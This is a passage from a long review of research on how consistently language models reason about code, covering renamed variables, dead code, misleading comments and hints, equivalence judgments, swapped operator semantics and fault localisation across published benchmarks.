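A model can predict `minimumCost('0011')` by tracing the loop. Neighbouring characters differ only at `i = 2`, where the program adds 2, so the answer is 2. A model that recognises the LeetCode problem can skip the loop. The problem is to find the minimum cost of making all the characters equal, where flipping a stretch from either end costs its length. Flipping the first two characters costs 2. A model might also recall the answer from memory. Both shortcuts are harder when the function is called `f` and its parameter `Var_1`.

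The models with the best original scores lost the most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost 16 to 18 points on LiveCodeBench after renaming, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 1.4. Across the 17 models, the correlation between original accuracy and points lost is 0.79. This is partly because stronger models have more right answers to lose, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost a larger share of its original score than Llama 3.1 70B did, 23% compared with 3%. Renaming cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama 3.1 405B from 23 points to 10, so more than half of that lead depended on the original names.

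Guessing from a name is a sensible strategy for a model that has to answer immediately, because names are usually accurate. But because of these guesses, the model's LiveCodeBench score overstates how well it can trace code.

Le and colleagues tested whether names help models recall memorised answers. They gave programs new inputs with different correct outputs, and counted how often a model still predicted the output from the published dataset. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times when the names were hard to tell apart, and twice when they were misleading. The counts were 9, 5 and 3 for Llama 4 Maverick, and zero in each case for DeepSeek-V3.

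This is good evidence that some recall happens and that names trigger it. But recall doesn't explain the accuracy losses in the same study. Le and colleagues asked four models to predict outputs step by step, using 96 of the more complex LiveCodeBench programs and 37 from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes. They tried four kinds of replacement name. These are the average changes in accuracy over the four models:

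| Replacement names | LiveCodeBench (points) | ClassEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders, such as `var1` | −7.0 | −3.7 |
| Strings that look alike | −14.1 | −9.3 |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | −9.4 | −1.8 |
| Misleading names | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Misleading names nearly eliminated GPT-4o's recall of old outputs, yet its accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. If its right answers had depended on recall, they should have disappeared too. Look-alike strings lowered accuracy much more, while leaving more of the recall intact. A plausible reason is that a model writing out its steps has to copy these strings repeatedly and can confuse one variable with another. That would be a difficulty in following the program, which people would have too.

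The samples are so small that each ClassEval program counts for 2.7 points, and DeepSeek-V3's 21-point loss with look-alike strings accounts for more than half of the ClassEval average in that row. The result for misleading names applies only to models that write out their steps, so it doesn't show that a misleading name is harmless when a model answers directly.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) showed the influence of familiar names well before these benchmarks existed. The researchers built 1,000 examples from Python code on GitHub, each starting with a line that swaps the names of two built-in functions, such as `len, print = print, len`. They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to a continuation that respected the swap and one that ignored it. Every model in this test, including the GPT-3 family, gave a higher probability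 to the code that ignored the swap, and in some families this tendency was stronger in the larger models. When shown both versions and asked which was correct, Anthropic's chat models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time and GPT-4 less than 4%.

In that task, models choose code rather than predict output, and the models tested are several generations old. The task is also harder than renaming, because the familiar name stays in place but now means something else.

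### Dead code

With all of Lam and colleagues' irrelevant code inserted, the function that adds up even numbers might look like this:

```python
nums = 59
def f(nums):
    while False:
        temp = nums
    def funct1():
        funct2()
    def funct2():
        funct1()
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The function still returns 6 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, but the program has 13 lines instead of 6. (Not all the added code is strictly dead. One of the study's false conditions is a call to `print`, which does run and write to the screen.)

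Adding dead code was the only pure rewrite that hurt more on CRUXEval (8.0 points) than on LiveCodeBench (3.9). Lam and colleagues think the descriptive names left in LiveCodeBench protected the models, but the results of the combined rewrite don't fit that explanation. If the names were protective, dead code should do more damage once they are removed, and the combined loss should be much larger than the sum of the separate losses. On LiveCodeBench the three separate losses add up to 14.0 points and the combined loss is 15.5. The excess of 1.5 points is about the same as the 1.3 on CRUXEval, which had no descriptive function names to remove.

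Length might explain the difference better, because CRUXEval's programs are shorter and the same insertions make up a larger share of the code. The study has no control that adds harmless text of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of irrelevant code from the effect of a longer prompt.

### Duplicated code

There is little evidence on how duplication affects predictions, whether it means a repeated statement, a loop body written out several times, or a second copy of a whole function in the prompt.

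CODECRASH tests repeated declarations, like `nums = 59` above, which reuses a parameter's name. But it always combines them with dead branches and functions that are never called, and reports one score for all three. The losses of 8.0 and 3.9 points therefore can't be attributed to the repeated declarations alone.

The best-known figures for unrolled loops are the 70-point falls reported by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, but these probably arise because the denominator included programs that couldn't be unrolled. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the loss after unrolling as a reason for its own study, but its experiment doesn't depend on that result. The researchers generated matched pairs of short Python programs, one with a `for` loop and the other with the same computation written out as a sequence of statements. The two programs have the same inputs and the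 same single-digit answer, and their variable names are random. This design comes closest to isolating the effect of repeating the loop body, though writing out every pass also removes the loop itself. The researchers used the pairs mainly to compare what happens inside a model.

None of the studies discussed here puts an unused exact copy of the function in the prompt. CODECRASH adds functions, but they are unrelated to the original.

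A cleaner experiment would be easy to run. One variant of `f` would repeat the line `total = 0` before the loop, and another would have a neutral comment of the same length there. If the repeated line harmed predictions more than the comment did, duplication would have an effect beyond that of added length.

### Misleading comments and print statements

Lam and colleagues created their misleading comments by having GPT-4o generate generic false statements about pieces of code such as loops, conditions and assignments, then selecting from them by hand. An example in their instructions describes a variable as "initialized but never populated". They also put similar statements into print calls, which run but don't affect the return value. Comments and prints had nearly the same effect, 12 points on CRUXEval and 15 to 16 on LiveCodeBench.

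The loss grew as the researchers added more comments, and grew faster for smaller models, but the added length could also have caused this. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* by keeping the number of tokens fixed. They wrote 45 short Python functions whose names or comments matched the code, then changed a word or two, such as "even" to "odd", to make the name or comment false. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

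When the description was made false but the code was left unchanged, accuracy on output prediction fell by 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 40 to 44 points for the other three models. Many of the wrong answers were exactly what the false description implied. The length of the description can't explain this, so its content matters.

The size of the effect doesn't generalise, however, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one of the four models they tested answered correctly with the true description and followed the false one. They needed such pairs to study the models' internal states, but this selection guarantees some loss of accuracy among those models.

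Telling a model to ignore comments hardly helps when it answers directly, without writing out its steps. Lam and colleagues tried this on LiveCodeBench, where misleading comments had lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 68% to 40%. The instruction raised it only to 42%, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B improved by 0.2 points or less. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its steps, the same instruction raised its score from 70% to 82%, compared with 92% without the comments. The direct answers probably don't reflect a decision to trust the comments, since the comments still affect them after an instruction to ignore them.

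### Incorrect hints

A misleading hint is more specific than a generic misleading comment. For `f([1, 2, 3, 4])`, it might be a comment stating that the function returns 10 because it adds up the whole list. Lam and colleagues placed plausible hints like this at function definitions and return statements. When answering directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32 points on LiveCodeBench and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 31, far more than either lost with generic misleading comments.

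The researchers also tested three reasoning models, one of them at two effort settings. These are the LiveCodeBench results:

| Model | Original accuracy | Combined rewrites | Misleading comments | Misleading prints | Incorrect hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −0.6 | −12.3 | −3.6 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
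| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

At high reasoning effort, o3-mini was correct on every original program, but its accuracy fell 28 points when hints were added, a larger drop than at low effort. On CRUXEval, hints lowered its accuracy by 13 points at high effort and 11 points at low effort. By contrast, higher effort halved the loss from generic comments.

Some of o3-mini's responses hit the limit of 20,000 tokens, but that can't explain the whole loss. Its responses to programs with hints averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% of them can have reached the limit, and probably far fewer did. The model may work out the right answer and then follow the hint instead, or it may treat the hint as the user's statement of what the code should return. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

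DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point on the same programs, so long reasoning doesn't in general make a model vulnerable to hints. However, its average response grew from about 900 tokens to 2,600 with the hints. QwQ-32B lost only one point overall, but on 4 of the 479 samples it wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these it first computed the right output, then repeatedly expressed doubt about it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

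### What written steps change

Asking the 17 ordinary models to work step by step reduced their average loss from 23% of the original score to 14%. The average gives half its weight to the combined rewrites, a quarter to hints, and an eighth each to comments and prints.

| Change | Relative loss, direct answers | Relative loss, written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combined rewrites | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Misleading comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
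| Misleading prints | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Incorrect hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |

The improvement looks smaller in percentage points, with the average loss falling from about 13 points to about 10. Written steps also raised average accuracy on the originals from about 57% to 78%, so each lost point is a smaller share of the score. Written steps clearly make models more accurate on every kind of program, but they close only about a quarter of the gap between originals and altered versions.

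Written steps helped most against hints, probably because a model that has traced the program has its own answer to compare with the hint. They helped least against misleading prints. A print statement is part of what the program does, so a faithful trace brings its false message into the model's working. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, written steps increased the relative loss caused by misleading prints from 32% to 42%.

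Reasoning models did better against pure rewrites. All three lost less than two points to the combined rewrites on both benchmarks, and o3-mini did so at both settings. The other models lost 13 to 16 points to the same rewrites when they answered directly, so most of that loss probably reflects the difficulty of tracing messy code in a single step rather than an inability to follow it when they can work through it in steps.

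### Newer models

Members of the same research group repeated four of the tests on newer models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, used programming problems from the websites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, and masked the function names. The seven reasoning models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Nine others, among them GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered directly. The average losses, relative to each model's original score, were:

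| Change | Seven reasoning models | Nine models answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Combined rewrites | 2.6% | 14.9% |
| Misleading comments | 7.4% | 22.7% |
| Misleading prints | 3.5% | 26.6% |
| Incorrect hints | 4.9% | 21.7% |

GPT-5 scored 99.5% on the original programs, and none of the changes moved its score by more than 0.5%. The published scores fit a test of 208 questions, which would mean that its number of correct answers never rose or fell by more than one. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 1.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro's losses were also small in the tests by Spiess and colleagues.

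The reasoning models are also mostly newer and stronger than the non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a closer comparison because they share a base model. R1 lost 1.5% to the combined rewrites and V3 lost 21%.

Some models lost accuracy even when reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell 8.6% under the combined rewrites with its thinking mode on. Misleading comments lowered accuracy by 13.6% for o4-mini and 27.6% for Qwen3-235B, but by only 4.9% for the smaller Qwen3-32B. Hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 5.9% here, so the near-complete resistance it showed on LiveCodeBench doesn't fully extend to other programs.

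Gao and colleagues report an average decline of 14.1% across all 16 models. That average combines two very different groups and represents neither well. It also predates the GPT-6 series, Gemini 4 and Anthropic's 2026 models.

### What happens inside the models

Accuracy figures can't show why a model's answer changes. Some researchers have looked for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token of the prompt. Most of this work uses open models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the strongest models.

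In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small model from scratch on programs made only of assignments, such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, followed by a question about one variable. Early in training, the model often took the shortcut of answering with the number on the first line, and its overall accuracy was 56%. Later it learned to follow chains of up to four assignments, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

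To see how the model made its predictions, Wu and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a run with a different starting number, and checked whether the prediction changed to match. In most programs, the number moved along the chain of variables from layer to layer. But when the answer was on the first line, the number often went straight to the output position. The model had kept its shortcut and added the general method of tracing variables, which shows that one network can contain both and that the form of the program can determine which one produces the answer. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether large models work this way.

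In large models, some information about what a variable does remains after the variable is renamed. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied roles such as accumulating a total, as `total` does in `f`. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each role from the activations of five open models. Given one variable with a role and a similar one without it, a probe scored the one with the role higher about 91% of the time. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered this by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

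So these models don't depend on a variable's name to represent its role, although the other names and comments stayed in place and may have helped. To test whether the models use this information, Vasson and colleagues tried to add or remove roles by altering activations while a model wrote code. These alterations often broke the programs, and they were not clearly more likely than random ones to change the role while leaving code that still passed its tests.

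Abdelsalam and colleagues have causal evidence about how misleading text alters a prediction. They ran a model on true and false descriptions of a function, copied the activation for one token at one layer from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference shifted between the two answers. Copying the changed word's activation had the strongest effect around layer 2. Around layers 10 and 11, the effect appeared at a small number of other tokens, usually one. By layers 23 to 26, it had reached the last token before the answer. In one example, where "odd" had replaced "even", the token at layers 10 and 11 was the `0` in the code's parity test.

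The false description therefore alters how the model processes the code, well before it chooses an answer. Changing the code and leaving the description alone produced the same sequence, so the sequence isn't specific to being misled. The method locates the information but doesn't identify the components that move it there.

Chen and colleagues studied pure rewrites using their matched loops and written-out versions. At each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they checked whether a probe could read the correct answer from the activation at the end of the prompt. They then inserted that activation into a prompt with the code removed and checked whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. On average across several kinds of program, the probe first succeeded about 11 layers before the second test did, in a model with 28 layers.

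The probe could read the answer from the loop and the written-out version at similar depths, but the two diverged before the model could use the answer. This suggests that they differ mainly in whether the model gets the answer into a usable form by its last layer, and less in whether it computes the answer at all. The researchers traced part of the difference to late layers in this one model, for programs with two variables. If the same is true of larger models, it would help explain why written steps and hidden reasoning reduce the effect of rewriting a program, since each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers.

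## Telling equivalent programs from programs that differ

A consistency test needs semantics-changing edits as a control, because a model that fails to notice changes will look perfectly consistent. Flipping one operator in `f` is enough:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 != 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

This version sums the odd numbers, so `f([1, 2, 3, 4])` now returns 4. If the model still predicts 6, its prediction doesn't reflect the edit, and its matching prediction for a renamed copy was not evidence that its predictions depend on what the code does.

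The edit has to change the program's output for the input in the question. On `[1, 2, 1]`, a program that sums the even numbers and one that sums the odd numbers both return 2, so a model is right to repeat its answer. Running both programs on the input reveals such cases.

A changed answer isn't enough either, because a model that guessed at random would change its answer after almost every edit. An evaluation can require the correct new answer, 4, or compare how often the model repeats its answer after edits that preserve the program's behavior and after edits that change it. The difference between these rates is zero both for a model that always repeats its answer and for one that guesses at random.

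### How often earlier models noticed a change

*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and three open code models with about 7 billion parameters on both kinds of edit. Each model first wrote Java and Python solutions to the 164 exercises in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and then predicted what its own code would return. Because each model had written the code itself, unfamiliarity couldn't explain its mistakes.

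For output prediction, the edits that preserved a program's meaning converted loops, swapped branches or renamed variables. The edits that changed its meaning negated a condition, removed a condition so that its block always ran, replaced an arithmetic operator, or deleted the line that gives a variable its value.

On average, the models gave the same prediction after 64% of preserving edits and a different prediction after 47% of changing ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models are better at ignoring harmless edits than at noticing harmful ones. The 47% figure also means the models repeated their answers after 53% of changing edits, only 11 points less often than after preserving ones. For Code Llama on Python, the gap was 4 points. DeepSeek-Coder on Java repeated its answer after 62% of renamings and 62% of negated conditions.

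The true gap may be larger, because Nguyen and colleagues don't report checking that each edit meant to change a program's behavior changed its output on the test input. Some edits also left no right answer. Deleting the line that sets a variable will usually make a Python program crash and stop a Java program from compiling, but the prompt still required the model to fill in a value. A perfect model would score 100% on the first measure and an unknown, lower score on the second, so comparing 64% with 47% doesn't show which ability is stronger.

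The same models were even less sensitive to changes when they summarised code. Code Llama described a function as a test for prime numbers. The researchers negated both of the function's conditions, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama gave nearly the same description. Model size made little difference, with versions of DeepSeek-Coder from 1.3 to 33 billion parameters scoring about the same.

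Hooda and colleagues had already tested code completion with counterfactual edits, which change what a program does. Nguyen and colleagues report that Hooda's team altered the control flow or data flow of programs, and that the ten models tested often completed the altered code incorrectly.

### Asking whether two programs are equivalent

A more direct test is to show a model both programs and ask whether they are equivalent. This is harder than predicting one output, because the answer has to hold for every input. If half the pairs are equivalent, guessing scores 50%.

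Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) describe SeqCoBench, the easier of the two main benchmarks, in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* They transformed short Python programs from coding exercises in ways that either preserved or altered their behavior, and used the exercises' own unit tests to help check the results.

*EquiBench* has 400 pairs in each of six categories, half of them equivalent. Its researchers took some pairs from programming contests and produced others with compilers and similar tools. These are the scores of 17 models from 2024 and early 2025:

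| How the equivalent programs differ | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python, renamed variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Python, both of these | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| x86-64 assembly, rewritten by an optimiser | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| CUDA (code for Nvidia's chips), reorganised for speed | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| C, dead code removed | 47.9% | 68.8% |

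OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score, 78.0%. Asking GPT-4o to write out its steps lowered its overall score from 65.0% to 62.5%, although doing so greatly improved its output predictions in the tests by Lam and colleagues. A likely reason is that a trace covers only one input, while showing that two programs are equivalent requires an argument about every input.

Overall accuracy can hide a strong preference for one answer. On the CUDA pairs, o1-mini recognised only 2.5% of the equivalent pairs and rejected 99% of the others, so it answered "not equivalent" almost every time. o3-mini recognised 27.5% and rejected 90.5%. The high rejection rates are weak evidence that the models can spot subtle differences, because the non-equivalent CUDA pairs came from different original programs.

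The researchers tried a subtler change on one CUDA pair that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent. One program contained two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. The researchers removed each command in turn, which lets threads read shared data before it is ready or overwrite data that others still need. The model called both broken versions equivalent to the original, but corrected itself after a hint about the missing commands. This is the same failure as answering 6 after the operator has flipped, though the evidence is only two edits to one program.

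### Why verdicts depend on the mix of pairs

Laneve and colleagues tested seven chatbots in early 2025 on 11 algorithms. The chatbots compared each algorithm with three equivalent variants, which contained redundant copies, redundant constants or both, and with four versions containing a bug. They rejected 93% of the buggy versions but accepted only 54% of the equivalent ones. When the prompt explained what kinds of rewrite to expect, they accepted 68% of the equivalent ones.

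The chatbots accepted more of the same equivalent variants when the prompt contained no buggy versions. They accepted 62% without the explanation and 71% with it. So whether a chatbot judged two programs equivalent depended partly on which other programs were in the prompt.

Since four of every seven comparisons involved a bug, answering "not equivalent" every time would have scored 57%. With the explanation in the prompt, the chatbots scored 82% overall. They did worst on variants that combined both kinds of clutter, judging only 49% correctly. Laneve and colleagues suspect that lists caused much of the difficulty. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so a change through one is visible through the other, but most of the chatbots seemed to treat the assignment as making a copy.

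The abstract reports that the chatbots failed to recognise equivalence in 41% of cases without context and 29% with it. The 41% averages results from the prompts with and without buggy versions, but the 29% matches only the result from the prompt without them. Averaging both prompts gives about 42% without context and 31% with it, so context helped slightly less than the abstract suggests.

The most recent results come from Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*. They tested nine models on samples from SeqCoBench, on two categories of EquiBench, and on PolyHuman, a new set of contest solutions written by people in C++, Java and Python. OpenAI's o4-mini did best:

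| Test | o4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| SeqCoBench | 97% |
| EquiBench, renamed variables | 91% |
| EquiBench, different algorithms | 82% |
| PolyHuman, equivalent pairs in one language | 80–84% |
| PolyHuman, non-equivalent pairs in one language | 83–93% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the code being human-written, but program length could also contribute. SeqCoBench programs average under 8 lines, while PolyHuman programs average from 35 lines in Python to 110 in Java.

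Some weaker models had the opposite bias from o3-mini and called nearly every PolyHuman pair equivalent. Mistral 7B accepted practically every equivalent pair but rejected only 2–3% of the non-equivalent ones. Llama 3.1 8B did almost the same, although the paper's text describes the Llama models as leaning towards "not equivalent". A study that reported only results on equivalent pairs would rank both models above o4-mini.

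PolyHuman also labels some pairs of programs as different when people might call them equivalent. A solution counts as incorrect if it fails a contest test for any reason, including taking too long. A model that calls a correct program and one that is too slow equivalent is therefore marked wrong, even if the two always return the same result. This could partly explain why o4-mini more often accepted non-equivalent pairs on harder problems, where slow solutions are probably more common.

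The verdicts of o4-mini also varied considerably between runs with identical settings, so a single verdict isn't a reliable measure of its ability to judge equivalence. Sun and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on program pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. That comparison is useful for studying why models fail, but it can't give overall scores for the newer models.

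### Searching for an input that separates two programs

When a model says that two programs are equivalent, we have only its opinion. A claim that they differ can come with something to run. Here is another rewrite of the original `f`:

```python
def f(nums):
    return sum({n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0})
```

The curly brackets build a set, which discards repeated values. Both versions return 6 on `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, but on `[2, 2]` this version returns 2 and the original returns 4. The list `[2, 2]` is therefore a separating input, which anyone can confirm by running both programs.

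So a tester can ask the model for an input on which the two programs should give different results, instead of asking for a verdict. A script then runs both programs on that input. If the results match, the script reports them to the model, which tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. A success proves that the programs differ, even if the model's reasoning was wrong. The same procedure could help a model judge a software patch, which it might otherwise do without running any code.

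The script has to reject inputs outside the agreed range, or a model could show a difference between two list functions by passing them a set. The script should also run each program more than once, in case the results are random.

Failing to find a separating input doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, but it can be informative if we know how often the search succeeds. We can measure that rate on pairs created by semantics-changing edits. Suppose half of the pairs are equivalent, and the model finds a separating input for 90% of those that differ. Out of 100 pairs, it will find no separating input for the 50 equivalent pairs and 5 of the pairs that differ. A pair for which it finds none is therefore equivalent with a probability of 50 in 55, or about 91%. This holds only if the new pairs are about as hard to separate as the ones used to measure the success rate.

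Random inputs take less compute to generate, but they can miss rare differences. For example, short lists drawn from a wide range of numbers seldom contain the same even number twice, while a model that has learned what curly brackets do can try `[2, 2]` straight away. Random inputs can also reveal differences that the model's inputs miss, so it makes sense to use both.

Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023), in *Turbulence*, use both fixed tests and random inputs to check programs that models write.

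Their benchmark also applies a kind of semantics-changing control to writing code. Each of its 60 questions comes in 100 versions that differ only in their details. For example, one question asks for the sum of the even numbers between two positions in a list, and the positions change from version to version. All five models they tested could solve some versions of a question but not others.

### Whether answers about the same run fit together

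A model's predictions about a single program can also contradict each other. For `f([1, 2, 3, 4])`, we might ask whether the line `total += n` ever runs, what `total` is after the second pass, which line runs next, and what the function returns. If the model predicts that `total += n` never runs but that the function returns 6, at least one of those predictions is wrong.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, created a benchmark called REval from questions like these. It has 3,152 problems, and each combines four tasks in a fixed order:

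1. Say whether a particular line runs.
2. Give the value and type of a variable after that line.
3. Identify the next line to run.
4. Predict the output.

The researchers assume that each task requires the knowledge needed for the one before, so their incremental consistency score gives no credit for a problem if the model gets a task right after getting an earlier one wrong. The model earns 1 point for a problem if all four answers are right, ½ if only the last is wrong, ¼ if only the first two are right, and ⅛ if only the first is right. Any other pattern earns nothing. The final score is the average number of points per problem, multiplied by 100. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5, and the average over 15 models was 10.3.

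These scores measure accuracy as well as consistency, so a model that gets all four tasks wrong earns zero, just like one that predicts the right output after naming the wrong next line. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5. It got 88% of the first task right, 71% of the second, 58% of the third and 83% of the fourth. If its successes on the four tasks were unrelated, it would score about 35, and if they overlapped as much as possible, about 62. (Both figures are approximate because REval counts each combination of program and input only once when it calculates output accuracy.) GPT-4 Turbo's answers were therefore somewhat more coherent than unrelated answers would be, but well short of the maximum.

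GPT-4 Turbo predicted the output correctly much more often than the next line, so it must have given a right output and a wrong next line in at least roughly a quarter of problems. This suggests it traces code poorly, but the two answers don't contradict each other the way different outputs for equivalent programs do. Someone who recognises that `f` adds up even numbers can answer 6 without following every line. A stricter test would count answers as inconsistent only if they cannot all be true.

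The researchers also asked one model, Code Llama 7B, to write out its reasoning. Its consistency score rose from 4.1 to 7.5, mainly because its answers about variables and the next line improved. But its accuracy on the final output fell from 63% to 56%, so a better consistency score doesn't guarantee better output predictions.

### Giving familiar operators new meanings

Changing the rules of a programming language can also change what a program does, even if the program's text stays the same. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small language similar to C. In its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, a model receives the language's formal rules and a program, and must give the final value of every variable.

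In one condition, familiar operators swap meanings, so `+` subtracts, `-` adds, and `x = 10 + 3` sets `x` to 7. In another, symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. A model that follows the rules should handle both. Python programmers meet a milder form of this artificial task when a class redefines what `+` does to its objects.

The researchers wrote the rules in two standard notations, small-step semantics and the K framework, which breaks execution into larger steps. Most models could match rules in either notation to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so difficulty reading the notation probably isn't the main cause of their errors. These are the scores of five reasoning models on short programs adapted from human-written code, with K first and small-step second:

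| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 99% | 97% / 98% | 94% / 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% / 100% | 79% / 79% | 94% / 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% / 100% | 41% / 63% | 84% / 95% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% / 98% | 71% / 7% | 82% / 86% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% / 95% | 21% / 3% | 72% / 77% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues summarise that new meanings and more complex programs lower scores by up to 40 to 60 points, but the results vary much more widely than that. When the operators swapped meanings, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost as many as 92 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost no more than 3.

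For the other four models, swapped operators lowered scores more than new symbols did. This is good evidence that the models were relying on learned habits, because a model has to look up the rules in both cases, but only the swapped operators already have a meaning that it must ignore. A score of 3% is also about what we would expect from a model that used the ordinary meanings throughout. Comparing the model's wrong answers with the results under the ordinary rules would show whether it did this.

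QwQ-32B was also inconsistent across the two notations, scoring 71% with one and 7% with the other. Both describe the same language, so the choice between them shouldn't affect the answer. o3-mini did better with the notation that QwQ-32B found harder, so neither is easier for every model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on long, automatically generated programs. It scored 69% with the operators' ordinary meanings and 26% or 39%, depending on the notation, when the operators were swapped. The drop could come from occasional slips rather than a complete return to the ordinary meanings. A typical run of these programs has 190 steps, compared with 20 for the short ones. One extra slip every 300 steps would spoil nearly half of the 190-step runs but only about 6% of the 20-step runs.

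Models did far worse at listing every step than at giving the final values. Only 4 of the 11 models ever produced a completely correct list of the rules applied and the values after each step. The best score was 35%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, on short programs whose final values it nearly always got right. This standard is demanding, since one wrong rule makes the whole answer count as wrong.

Some of the same researchers gave models a simpler task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026). A model had to say whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which of the language's rules it would break. The researchers took 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were dividing by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, placing `break` outside a loop,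 and placing `continue` outside a loop. They tested only open models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

This time new symbols did more harm than swapped operators, the reverse of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench. On the short programs, the median fall was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped operators. The choice of faults can account for this reversal, so it need not count against the explanation based on habit. The swapped language exchanges multiplication and division but keeps the meanings of the remainder operator, `break` and `continue`. Of the five faults, only division by zero looks different, and it makes up 17% of the test. A model that completely ignored the new meanings would therefore lose about 17 points, close to the median fall of 19.

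Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell when the operators swapped meanings. When new symbols replaced `break` and `continue`, the models' ability to identify the two faults involving them fell more than their ability to identify the others.

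## Consistency in finding bugs, writing assertions and proving code correct

Anyone can check an output prediction by running the program. It is harder to check whether a model has found the right bug, correctly stated what a circuit must do, or judged a patch fairly. People would like models to do these tasks, and researchers have tested most of them with semantics-preserving transformations. The reported losses range from nothing measurable to 78%, partly because the studies count losses differently.

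### Finding the faulty line

The 78% comes from *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025). The study planted simple faults, such as a loop that stops one step early or a misplaced `return`, in 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines. A model received the faulty program with a description of what the program should do, and had to name the faulty line. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

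Whenever a model found a fault, the researchers rewrote the program and asked the same model again in a fresh conversation. They inserted dead code, added misleading comments, gave variables misleading names or, in Java only, shuffled the order of the functions. They also combined some of these changes and repeated each change up to eight times within a program. The whole study has 750,013 tasks.

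The 78% is the share of rewritten programs in which models missed a fault they had found in the original, with each rewritten program counted separately. Counting a fault as missed if a model failed on at least one of its many rewrites would produce a high number much more easily. The results for each kind of change confirm that the 78% was not counted that way. Models found the fault again in 29% of programs with misleading names, 26% with misleading comments and 20% with dead code. Shuffling functions lowered accuracy by 83%, which leaves 17%, because models had initially found every fault in this part of the study. The four figures average 23%, close to the 22% that remains after subtracting the 78%.

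Keeping only the successes creates a different problem, because some of them may have been luck. The models found about 26% of the faults in the first round, by a simple average of the published scores. If every fault had a 26% chance of being found each time, a model asked again about the unchanged program would miss 74% of the faults it had just found. Real models are more consistent than that, but Haroon and colleagues don't report this repeat miss rate, so an unknown part of the 78% has nothing to do with rewriting.

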